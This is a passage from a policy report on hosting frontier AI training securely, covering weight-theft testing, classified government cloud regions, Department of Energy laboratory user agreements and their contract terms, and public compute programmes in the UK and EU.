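The easiest sign to measure is a growing number of exceptions. A tenant needs a library that hasn't passed review, or a larger cap for one week, and the host agrees. The host should record each exception with an owner and an expiry date, and report every month how many are open and how many are still in use past that date. If the second number keeps rising, the facility is no longer operating under its written rules. The host should also track changes to the cap, because a limit that has risen five times and never fallen is no longer based on a calculation about theft.

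Unofficial copies are harder to find, because the people who make them usually mean well. An engineer who fears losing a month of work may save a spare checkpoint on an ordinary cloud account, or a team may keep a slightly older model outside because the approved route takes too long. The host can compare the checkpoints the training system wrote with those the host still holds or has a record of deleting, and seek an explanation for any that are missing. Tenants should also search their own outside storage for files that look like weights and tell the host what they find.

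Falling use can be a warning too. If a tenant's staff spend less time on the site's terminals while the tenant's research continues at the same pace, the work has probably moved somewhere less secure.

The most direct way to test the facility's security is to try to steal from it. NIST's catalogue, on which the SL5 draft builds, calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. Testers can place a dummy 2-terabyte model in an enclave and try to remove it through the answer channel, the management network, the backup system and a storage device carried out by a technician. The host should tell its tenants how far each attempt got and how long it took to detect.

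## Deciding how much to copy from classified government clouds

The US government already keeps secret information in classified cloud regions. These are groups of government-approved data centres, cut off from the internet, that commercial companies run for many customers at once. Copying one would save a new programme a lot of design work. But agencies use these regions mostly to store data and run finished software, and training a large model has different requirements.

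### How a classified region works

Typically the cloud company supplies the servers and the people who run them. The government accredits the system, which means formally deciding that it is secure enough for a given kind of information. For military customers, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, makes that decision. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into impact levels according to how sensitive the information is.

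| Impact level | Information | Who may run the systems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Sensitive but unclassified, including material that directly supports military operations | US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents |
| 6 | Classified up to Secret | US citizens with a thorough background investigation and a clearance |
| 7 | The most highly classified | Separate policies apply |

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a "semi-official term", and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) covers nothing above Secret. Impact levels also measure something different from RAND's security levels, which depend on the attacker a system should stop, so approval at Impact Level 6 does not prove that a site meets SL4.

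At level 6, the provider must use dedicated servers in buildings approved for classified work. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that the cloud region may connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information. This rule also covers administrators' systems, so the provider's ordinary engineers can't log in from outside. Operators must be US citizens with clearances, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide by the cloud security assessor Coalfire.

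This separation delays software updates. Engineers write the update outside, and cleared staff then have to check it, carry it across and install it. New services also need approval before customers can use them, so AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps a separate list of those authorised at level 6.

Nobody publishes figures for the delay, but one anonymous official gave a rough idea of its effect on ordinary work. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the official said in September 2026 that 20 minutes with a commercial AI model at home could replace four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so slow updates may be only part of the problem.

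It is easier for customers to share a cloud provider's accreditation than to obtain their own. DISA publishes one set of requirements for cloud providers and another for the offices that put systems on the cloud. It can assess the provider's buildings, servers and staff once, so each customer has to show only that its own part is secure.

### From one CIA contract to a gigawatt of planned capacity

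The model began with a $600 million, ten-year contract that the CIA awarded to Amazon in 2013. The Columbian's *Amazon shifted strategy in CIA bid* describes a plan for the agency to own the data centre and Amazon to manage it, the first time the company had put a customer's servers on the customer's premises. IBM challenged the award, and Amazon had to go to court to keep it. *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (Sverdlik, 2014) reports that the cloud went live in August 2014 for all 17 intelligence agencies.

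Amazon opened a Secret region in 2017 for the same agencies and for contractors with access to Secret networks, according to AIwire (2017). The CIA later bought cloud services from several companies under a multibillion-dollar contract. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* reports that Google confirmed it was one of them. By the end of 2025 Amazon had added a second Secret region and a second Top Secret region.

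The newest regions and services are meant for AI as well as storage. Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 on its 1.3 gigawatts of extra government capacity, which will include its own Trainium chips, Nvidia chips and tools for training models. In June the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, launched a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear data (NNSA, 2026). In July the AI cloud company CoreWeave said it would run its platform inside secure government-approved facilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation, which a commercial cloud company can't easily do alone.

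Amazon also opened its Secret cloud to defence contractors' own classified projects in June 2026. Contractors had generally needed to build their own secure computer rooms for such work. Amazon now offers them a pay-as-you-go service that it can set up in days, and Northrop Grumman was the first user. This is the closest existing service to hosted compute for private companies, though only organisations already in the government's programme for cleared contractors can use it.

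### Commercial AI models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to deploy their technology at impact levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon published no payments or start dates. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raised concerns that the tools could be misused and that Congress and the public would learn little about their use.

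After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from the company's models to other suppliers by September. The ban on Anthropic predated the May agreements, so this took more than four months even with strong political pressure. A research team that changes its training code every day could not work at that pace.

The agreements show that commercial models can run on classified networks, but they offer much less protection to the models' developers. A copy of the weights on a Secret network may be very hard to steal, but the developer trained the model elsewhere and keeps its own copies there. Classified clouds exist to protect the government's data, and the model is brought in from outside like any other software.

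### Testing the model against frontier training

Amazon doesn't say how many chips its 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity will hold. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the total would be about 650,000 chips. But Amazon will divide the capacity among its government regions, and each region contains several separate sites so that one can fail without stopping the others. An even split across six regions with three sites each would put about 36,000 chips at each site.

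At $2 an hour per chip, a 90-day run on one whole site would cost about $156 million, while the industry's most expensive runs cost several hundred million. On these assumptions, the site could hold seven tenants with 5,000 chips each but would be too small for a leading laboratory's largest run. Filling the site with these tenants would also displace the government agencies for which Amazon is building it.

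Chip makers release new AI chips every year or so, and a host that had to repeat a full accreditation for each generation would always be behind. The developer's code is a bigger problem because it changes daily. A host can avoid both problems if the accreditation covers the site's boundary, including the cap on outgoing data, and lets the host replace approved types of equipment inside it.

The level 6 rules would exclude the many researchers at American AI companies who are foreign citizens. The rules for levels 4 and 5 admit permanent residents. A host could apply the level 6 rules to its own administrators and separate vetting to its tenants' researchers, who would work through terminals and never handle the servers. A private company's model weights are not normally classified, so the law doesn't require the host to copy the level 6 rules.

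**Price.** Amazon's published announcements don't include prices for AI chips in the Secret region. The CIA's original contract averaged $60 million a year, which is less than one tenant would pay to rent 5,000 AI chips for a year at $1.50 an hour each, the lowest rate used earlier. Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits to help contractors move classified work to its cloud. If one company received all of it, it could rent 5,000 chips for eight to sixteen weeks. These amounts fit ordinary software and small AI projects, so they are of little use for estimating what a training site would cost.

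**Time to accreditation.** The CIA's cloud took about a year from contract to launch, despite a lawsuit. Opening an existing region to contractors' own projects took several years of work with the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and the agency that oversees contractors' security, according to MeriTalk. AWS says a company starting from nothing can take more than three years to get access to classified computing, but AWS sells a way to shorten the wait, so it has a reason to emphasise the longest cases.

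A host that bought its chips before a three-year wait for approval could lose much or all of their useful life, because servers may last only three to seven years. The host should get the building, staff and procedures approved first and order the chips last.

### Failures in government clouds and networks

**Microsoft's foreign engineers.** In 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that engineers in China had helped to maintain Microsoft's cloud for the Defense Department for nearly a decade. The cloud held information at impact levels 4 and 5, so it was sensitive but not classified. Microsoft got around the citizenship rule by employing "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who worked as follows:

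1. An engineer in China took on a maintenance job.
2. An escort in the United States joined the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer sent the escort the commands to run.
4. The escort pasted them into the government's system, often without understanding them.

One job advertisement offered escorts $18 an hour and required a clearance but no technical skills. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme said an escort would not recognize a harmful program if it had an innocent name. Another former employee argued that activity logs and other safeguards left little risk. Logs help investigators afterwards but would not stop a command that copied a model's weights. ProPublica found no proof that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack.

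The Defense Department had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the cloud directly, but a Microsoft manager considered this too expensive. The operators of a shared AI site would also be tempted to save money on staff, because few people are both cleared and skilled at running AI chips. The site's budget should therefore include salaries for qualified engineers from the start.

Accreditation didn't catch the problem. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems, and the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers in September 2025. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon also required suppliers to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. A host could go further by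 checking its list of approved administrators against the login records every month and asking a sample of escorts to explain the commands they ran.

**The breach of Cloud One.** Cloud One is a US Air Force platform that runs scores of applications on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In November 2026, Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported that the Air Force had discovered intruders during an upgrade. According to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), the intruders had entered earlier in the year and reached the control plane, the software that manages the rest of the platform. It remained unknown who they were or whether they stole anything. Reports said that no classified systems were affected.

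Using several suppliers didn't protect Cloud One, because one management layer connected them all. A shared AI site would have the same weakness if a single control plane managed every tenant's chips, which is another reason to give each tenant its own management network.

In the same month, NSA's internal classified network, NSANet, suffered three days of disruption, and the agency told many employees to stay away or come in late. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems failed to restart after staff patched PHP, a common programming language. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also linked the outage to repairs for security flaws. NSA called it "scheduled routine maintenance", so it is unclear how urgent the repairs were. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*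 that officials insisted there had been no cyberattack.

NSANet is an internal network rather than a commercial cloud region, but a host would face the same choice about when to install patches. Delaying a patch leaves tenants exposed to a known flaw, while rushing it may halt every training run at once. The host could test each patch on a small copy of the site, then install it on one tenant's systems at a time, pausing each run after a checkpoint. It should record the number of days between each patch's release and its installation, and the hours of training lost to each installation.

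### What to copy and what to change

| Feature of classified regions | Choice for a shared training site |
|---|---|
| Approved buildings and guarded sites | Copy. A new hall on an existing site could use its guards, and the draft SL5 standard already starts from similar building rules. |
| Separation from the internet | Copy, but give each tenant its own exit and control plane. Government customers trust one another more than competing developers do. |
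| Connection to SIPRNet | Leave out. Tenants don't need a military network, and joining it would bring clearance rules and another route for attackers. |
| One accreditation for many customers | Copy for the building, the host's staff and the shared systems. Each tenant's code would need separate and faster checks. |
| Cleared US citizens as operators | Copy for the host's administrators, if the host can pay for skilled ones. |
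| Cleared organisations as the only customers | Replace with vetting that doesn't require a clearance. |
| Advance approval of each service | Replace with approval of the update process, followed by regular inspections. |
| Several sites for reliability | Leave out for training, which runs best on chips close together. Keep a protected backup of checkpoints elsewhere. |

### What a small developer gains from the same cloud companies

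A smaller developer would gain most from accreditation, since the cloud company has already paid for it and can spread the cost over many customers. But the companies that run classified regions also sell AI models. Amazon offers its own Nova models to government customers, and Google and Microsoft compete for the same contracts. A developer with a promising new model would therefore be relying on a rival, or a rival's business partner, to protect it.

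Contracts can forbid the cloud company to look at its tenants' weights, but its administrators would still have physical access to the servers. Confidential computing reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. Power readings and the size of an order would also reveal something about a tenant's plans. The government could require the people who run the site to report to a separate unit that has no role in developing models, and then audit their access itself.

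Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*, also notes that requirements for cleared staff and approved buildings have made it hard for small defence companies to get products into classified use. An AI developer with no defence contracts would probably find them harder still to meet. A newer company can get in, as Reflection did when it became one of the eight companies in the Pentagon agreements, but Reflection had Nvidia's backing. The agreement gives it a route to a large customer, which is more useful for sales than for protecting a model during training.

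CoreWeave's arrangement with Leidos may be better to copy. CoreWeave knows how to run large numbers of AI chips, and Leidos knows how to get a site approved, so neither has to learn the other's business. CoreWeave mainly rents out chips, so it competes less with its tenants than Google or Amazon does. But its biggest customers are the largest AI laboratories, and they might get the newest chips first unless the government reserves some for smaller developers.

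Free credits could make a small developer dependent on one cloud company. Amazon has announced a $1 billion credit scheme to help intelligence agencies move to its cloud. If a developer builds its training code around Amazon's chips and tools because the first year is cheap, leaving later may mean rewriting much of that code. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the department's reliance on a single AI model a mistake.

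Having several companies manage one shared site would give attackers more ways in, as it did at Cloud One. The government could instead appoint a different operator for each site, but with fewer than about eight tenants it could hardly justify one site, let alone two. The practical choice for a small programme is one operator, on a fixed-term contract that lets the government replace the company without moving the chips.

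## Writing hosting terms from the record of US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy already sells time on some of the country's most powerful computers to private companies, and it has had standard terms for paying users since at least 1991. A new programme could start from those terms, but the department designed them mainly for companies that bring a sample to a rare instrument, measure it and leave. A tenant that trains a model would create its main product on the host's machines, and it could lose control of that product under several ordinary clauses.

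### Four ways a company can use a laboratory

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them, so a company usually signs its contract with the contractor. The department's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* describes two agreements for outsiders who come to use a machine, and names two others that may suit commercial work better.

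| Agreement | What the company pays | Who owns the results | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proprietary user agreement | Its own research costs, and usually nothing for the machine | Each side owns its own inventions | The public |
| Proprietary user agreement | Full cost, in advance | The company, if it claims its inventions | The company, plus the government and laboratory for whatever it hands over or leaves behind |
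| Cooperative research and development agreement | A negotiated share | Usually each side owns its own inventions, and the government keeps a licence | Both partners; the public may have to wait up to five years |
| Work for others | Full cost, including laboratory staff | Negotiated | The company and the staff who do the work |

The main route to free time on the US Department of Energy's largest unclassified supercomputers is INCITE, a programme for open research. It allocates time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago. INCITE expects teams to find their own money for salaries and to publish their results. The publishing condition rules out a commercial model with private weights, but a small developer could use the programme for publishable work such as safety research.

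A company that does proprietary research at a national laboratory pays the full cost and can keep its results confidential. Berkeley Lab, for example, does not let its own staff take part in this research. If the equipment is too delicate or dangerous for visitors, laboratory staff may operate it for them without becoming partners in the research. This is a useful precedent for a shared AI site, where the host's technicians would run the chips but should have no claim on the model.

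**Cooperative research.** Under this type of agreement, the laboratory and the company share a project. The laboratory can contribute people and equipment but not cash. Federal law lets the laboratory withhold the project's new data from the public for up to five years, and trade secrets that the company already had stay protected for longer. Five years is probably long enough for weights, which newer models soon overtake, but a good training method may still be valuable after that. This agreement would suit joint work on security equipment, such as the sealed module for weights that RAND wanted, better than training a company's own model.

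Under a **work for others** arrangement, a company orders a job and laboratory staff do it. The Department of Energy now calls these arrangements Strategic Partnership Projects. A small developer could use one to have a weapons laboratory examine its chips for tampering.

The proprietary user agreement is the closest of the four to hosted compute. Its standard text is attached to the Department of Energy's 2008 *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*. The department can revise that text without issuing a new waiver, so a designer should check the current version before copying any clause.

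### Clauses that could cost a developer its model

Under the 2008 text, the company must remove its confidential data before the agreement ends. The government gains "unlimited rights" in anything left behind, so it may use, copy or publish the material and let others do the same. Model weights almost certainly count as technical data under the agreement's broad definition, so a single checkpoint forgotten on a backup disk would trigger the clause.

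Either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, which may be too short for a tenant to retrieve its model from a site that limits the rate of outgoing data. At 1 megabyte a second, a tenant could take out about 2.6 terabytes in 30 days, enough for one copy of a 2-terabyte model and a few of its logs. At 4 kilobytes a second, it could take out only about 10 gigabytes, or 0.5 per cent of the model. A stricter limit protects the weights better but lets the tenant retrieve less of them before it leaves. A training contract therefore needs a separate exit procedure, such as a supervised transfer on encrypted disks followed by verified deletion.

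The company must also mark each confidential document on its cover and on every page that needs protection. Anything it hands over unmarked falls under unlimited rights too. Page marking suits a laboratory report but not weights and training logs, which have no pages. Even proper marking only prevents disclosure outside the government and the contractor, so one federal agency could pass the data to another.

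A laboratory may also choose a version of the agreement that denies confidentiality to data first produced at its site, unless the data contain secrets the company already had. This rule would cover the weights of a model trained there, because they are first produced at the site. A developer could argue that the weights contain its existing methods, but it shouldn't have to win that argument to keep its model private.

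The terms on inventions are more generous. The company can own whatever it invents, and the government takes no general licence and has no march-in rights, which would let it force the owner to license an invention to others. The company must report each invention to a government patent lawyer within six months. The Department of Energy reasoned in 2008 that paying users rarely invent anything on site, because they mostly test work they have already done elsewhere. But AI researchers often improve their methods while a model is training, and a developer that wanted to keep such an improvement secret would still have to report it to the government in writing.

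These ownership terms are available only to companies that pay with private money. If a federal agency funds the work, that agency's rules on inventions apply instead, and the laboratory is supposed to check where the money came from. Small developers who spend a programme's grant at a hosted site could therefore lose the terms that made the site acceptable, so the programme should write the same ownership terms into the grant.

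The contractor is liable for lost or damaged property only in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence, and neither side is liable for the other's indirect losses. If spies copied a tenant's weights because the host was slow to install a patch, the tenant would probably recover nothing. A host could not insure the full value of a model, but it could accept liability up to a fixed sum, which would give it a financial reason to patch on time.

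A small company can do little to change these terms by itself. The laboratory can't change the clauses on data, inventions, scheduling, liability or termination without approval from the department's contracting officer, and the form warns that asking for changes will probably delay access. A start-up with a training run waiting will usually sign the terms as written. The programme should therefore negotiate one new template with the department before it admits anyone.

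### How much machine time companies get

INCITE allocates up to 60 per cent of the available time on the department's leading open machines. A second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, allocates 30 per cent, and laboratory directors allocate the last 10 per cent. INCITE (2026) gave the same split for 2027.

Companies get a small part of the first share. Bykov (2025), in *INCITE Proposal Workshop*, reported that 81 of the 146 teams that applied for 2025 succeeded. Industry led 7.4 per cent of the successful projects, or six, though companies' share of the hours could be higher or lower. Teams asked for about 2.4 times the time available on both Frontier and Aurora. Reviewers thought 92 per cent of the proposals had merit, but only 41 per cent of the new ones succeeded, so a shortage of machine time probably explains most of the rejections.

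Applications close once a year, at the end of June, and winning projects start the following January. A developer that misses the deadline by a week waits about 18 months to start. Laboratory directors accept requests all year, but they award at most thousands of node-hours (a node is one server), which is enough to test code and far too little to train a large model.

Jobs still have to queue after an award. NERSC's *NUG Metrics 2022* (2022) showed an 81-day backlog of GPU jobs at the department's computing centre in Berkeley. That figure is old, and it measures the total work in the queue rather than how long each job waited.

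Companies that want confidentiality go through the same peer review as everyone else. For 2025 the programme used 108 reviewers from universities, laboratories and companies around the world, and each proposal included a narrative of up to 15 pages. An AI developer would have to explain its training plan to people who might work for a competitor. A hosted site should use a few vetted reviewers bound by confidentiality, and ask only for what they need to judge the security risk and the number of chips needed.

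### Pricing 10,000 chips for 30 days

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 chips for 30 days. That is 10,000 × 24 × 30, or 7.2 million chip-hours.

The newest machine open to paying companies is Lux, at Oak Ridge. According to the OLCF, the computing centre there that runs it, Lux has just over 4,000 AMD chips in more than 500 nodes and supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of that time is for paid, confidential work. The run would not fit at the requested size because it would take at least 75 days on the whole machine, including the half reserved for government science. It would also use 51 per cent of a year's paid time, and AMD keeps some of that time for its own testing because it helped pay for Lux.

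Frontier is large enough for the run. It has four chips per node, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, so the developer would need 2,500 nodes and 1.8 million node-hours. That is about 2.6 times the average INCITE award on Frontier. Frontier's chips were already in service in 2022, so an hour on them would also accomplish less than an hour on Lux.

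The OLCF charges paying users the department's "User Facility rate", but its description of Lux includes no dollar figure, so the price has to be estimated from rougher evidence.

| Basis for the price | Per chip-hour | 7.2 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A university's cost-recovery rate for an older Nvidia chip | $0.84 | $6.0 million |
| Average award on Frontier, if worth $3–7 million | $1.08–2.51 | $7.8–18.1 million |
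| Market price used by Denain and Wu | $1.50–3.00 | $10.8–21.6 million |

The lowest price comes from South Dakota State University's *HPC Cluster Resource Allocation and Cost Recovery Model* and is not an Energy Department rate. The middle row uses Bykov's remark that the average award is worth "several million dollars", a vague indication of price from the department itself. A proposed rule summarised by PolicyRisk would add a federal administrative charge of 1 per cent, up to about $200,000.

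The $20 million a year assumed earlier for joining a secure site is close to the top of this $6–22 million range. A developer that came for a single month could therefore spend about as much on joining as on the chips, or more than three times as much. Hosting makes more sense for tenants that stay for a year or more and also run their experiments there.

The standard agreement also requires an advance before work starts. Even the "partial" advance covers roughly the last four months of costs, so a developer would have to pay for a 30-day run in full before it begins. The host sets its rates each financial year and can revise them during the year. A fixed price for each run and monthly payments would suit a small developer better.

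A public host can be more flexible, as Lux is. Paid projects there can start in any month and last from six months to five years. The minimum purchase per six months is 175,000 node-hours, or 1.4 million chip-hours, which many small developers could afford at market prices of about $2 million to $4 million.

### Security on the open machines

Frontier and Lux use what the department calls Moderate controls, based on the middle of three levels in NIST's catalogue. INCITE describes shared, backed-up storage where access controls separate each project's files, and warns that the centres cannot guarantee zero risk. Lux's users can also access Frontier's main file system. A developer's checkpoints could therefore be stored alongside the files of dozens of research teams. That may be fine for a materials simulation, but it falls well short of the separate storage a shared AI site needs. These machines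 probably offer less protection against a foreign state than the leading AI companies already have.

The laboratories have also had serious lapses. In 1999, Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who had copied nuclear weapons codes from the classified network to an open one and then to portable tapes. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, prosecutors dropped 58 others, and the government never proved that he was a spy. In 2011, Oak Ridge disconnected from the internet after employees opened emails disguised as messages from human resources and attackers began to take data. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach a small number of the Department of Energy's systems, including some at its nuclear weapons agency.

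The Lee case is the most relevant to model weights. The site had guards, cleared staff and an isolated network, but a trusted employee could still move large files out of it. A host's theft tests should therefore include an attempt by an authorised insider.

Rules on foreign staff vary with the type of laboratory. The open computing programmes judge foreign teams on the same criteria as American ones, and foreign teams led four of the 81 INCITE projects in 2025. Individual foreign citizens still need the laboratory's approval for access. The weapons laboratories have stricter rules, and since 2025 US law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas unless the government grants a waiver. A site at Oak Ridge or Argonne could therefore admit some researchers whom Livermore or Los Alamos would have to turn away. If a tenant's staff work through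 terminals elsewhere, the programme needs to find out early whether remote access counts as admission.

### Training on classified machines

The user agreements cover unclassified machines. Classified supercomputers at the three weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) serve the government's own work, and AI companies have mostly been involved as suppliers. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. OpenAI had trained those models elsewhere.

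Running a company's finished model is much easier for a laboratory than letting the company train one, because for training the company's engineers would need constant access to a network that most of them may not enter. CSIS mentions the possibility of training frontier models at these laboratories, but its examples all involve government researchers using AI for government work, not a private developer training its own commercial model on a classified machine. Such a project might be secret, so the programme's designers should ask the weapons agency whether there has been one. Unless it confirms a precedent, they should budget for this kind of training as something new.

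CSIS also raises an objection to putting AI companies beside weapons work. A spy who broke into a shared site to steal a model might appear to be probing nuclear systems, and the United States might respond more harshly than to ordinary theft. That prospect could deter some thieves, but it could also turn a commercial theft into a military crisis. CSIS cites no case of this happening, so the risk is hard to weigh, but it is still a good reason to keep tenants' networks entirely separate from the laboratory's, even if they share a fence and guards. Separate networks would also help investigators show quickly what an intruder was after.

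### The Genesis Mission and data centres on federal land

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. According to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), by its first anniversary the programme had started 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and companies and other partners had supplied $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. In October 2026 the department added $159 million in larger, second-phase awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

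Little of this is meant for a company that wants to train and sell its own model. The projects pursue scientific and national goals, such as faster licensing of nuclear plants and better planning of the electricity grid. A small developer could join one as a partner, but competition is fierce. A $293 million funding call in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

Lux is the most useful part of the record for a hosting programme because it shows how quickly a laboratory with existing halls, power and staff can add about 4,000 chips. Oak Ridge announced the machine in October 2025, and by November 2026 it ranked 14th in the world. The department says Lux went from plan to operation in under a year. However, Lux didn't need shielded rooms or separate enclaves for competing tenants.

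The mission also shows how a new AI programme can anger a laboratory's existing users. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, noted reports that the department's science office was diverting research funds to Genesis, and that its head, Darío Gil, disputed them. Even if the reports are wrong, scientists would probably resist a scheme that gave their machine time to private companies, so a hosting programme should have its own budget line and chips.

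The department has also offered its land to private data centre companies. In July 2025 it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as the four sites where companies would lease land and build at their own expense. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 department sites with two private data centre sites and three retired power plants. Two department sites scored among the best, the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus, but neither was among the four. RAND compared power, infrastructure and local conditions for 2030, so its ranking doesn't measure how hard each site would be to spy on.

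Federal land gives a data centre no special protection if the company designs the building for ordinary customers. As landlord, the department could use the lease to require shielding and guarded cable routes, and to reserve a share of the chips for smaller developers at market price, but it would have to do so before construction starts. The sites are also unlikely to suit a developer that needs to train a model next year.

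### Checklist of contract terms

The middle column describes the 2008 proprietary user agreement, except where it cites another source. The last column lists changes for a tenant that trains its own model.

| Term | Existing practice | Terms for hosted training |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company may claim its inventions | The contract names weights, checkpoints, code and logs as the tenant's property |
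| Confidentiality | Covers only material the company has marked | Covers everything the tenant stores or creates, with no marking |
| Government access | Marked data may circulate within the government | The contract lists who may see what, and for which purposes |
| End of stay | The government gains unlimited rights in data left behind | No rights pass; the host deletes leftovers and proves it |
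| Notice | 30 days, for any reason | No termination during a training run except for a serious breach; enough time to move the weights safely |
| Inventions | A written report on each, within six months | Reports only on inventions made jointly with the host's staff |
| Public money | The funding agency's rules replace these terms | The same ownership terms for tenants with grants |
| Scheduling | At the host's sole discretion | Fixed dates and chips, with refunds for lost hours |
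| Price | Payment in advance; rates can change during the year | A fixed price per run and monthly bills |
| Admission | Outside peer review, in INCITE's case | A few vetted reviewers bound by confidentiality |
| Foreign staff | Site rules, decided case by case | A written list of who may qualify and a deadline for each decision |
| Halting work | The host may stop a user who breaks the rules | A named official decides, and the contract says who pays for idle chips |
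| Outgoing data | No specific term | A numerical limit; only both parties together can raise it |
| Theft or intrusion | No duty to warn users; liability for property only after gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Notice within a day, access to the findings and compensation up to a fixed sum |
| Final report | A public description of the work | A short summary that leaves out the model's size, methods and training dates |
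| Disputes | Ombudsman, mediation, then court | The same, plus a decision within 48 hours when a dispute has stopped a run |

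## Selecting tenants and allocating public AI compute

Three public programmes already allocate government-funded AI chips to companies and researchers: the UK's AI Research Resource, the EU's AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource. They exist to make chips affordable, and there is no sign that any of them reaches SL4, but they are still the best evidence on who applies when chips are free and how allocation goes wrong.

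### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's programme became fully operational in July 2025. In April 2026 it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, at Cambridge, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, had replaced Dawn, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the government's research funding agency. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the £36 million investment would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold.

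Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Its designers expected the total to exceed £300 million, including power and staff for five or six years (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). The government has promised a further £1 billion to expand the whole programme twentyfold by 2030.

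Companies have several ways to apply. The Rapid Access route gives any UK-registered small or medium-sized business 20,000 chip-hours, with a wait of at most two weeks. Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI start-ups, offers up to 1 million chip-hours each, but only to what its *Offer Beyond Investment* describes as "a small number of strategically significant AI companies".

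Demand for these larger awards far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year if every chip ran continuously. The government responded by doubling the compute set aside for start-ups.

The chips are free, but UK subsidy law makes companies pay part of each project's cost. The *AI open access call* (2026) capped free chip time at 70 per cent of a small company's project costs for early research and 45 per cent for product development. A small company that won 1 million chip-hours to develop a product, worth $1.5 million to $3 million at the market prices used earlier, would have to spend about $1.8 million to $3.7 million of its own money on staff and other costs.

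The University of Bristol counted about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year, but didn't say how many came from companies.

### The EU's AI Factories and planned gigafactories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputing centre with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, counted 19 factories and 13 smaller branches in April 2026. This count overstates the available capacity, because ten of the factories were still waiting for their new machines in January (Axner, 2026). The number and type of chips also differ from site to site.

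Industry can use up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's time on the machines, according to the ADR Association (2025). Small AI companies pay nothing, while other companies can pay by the hour (LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*). A designer should ask EuroHPC how many companies the sites have served before copying the model, because the number of sites is a poor guide to this.

The EU also plans up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) lists a public contribution of up to €10 billion and expected private investment of at least €20 billion. Each site must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. In return for their money, the EU and the member states will receive a share of the computing time for five years, as EuroHPC JU explained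 before the competition opened.

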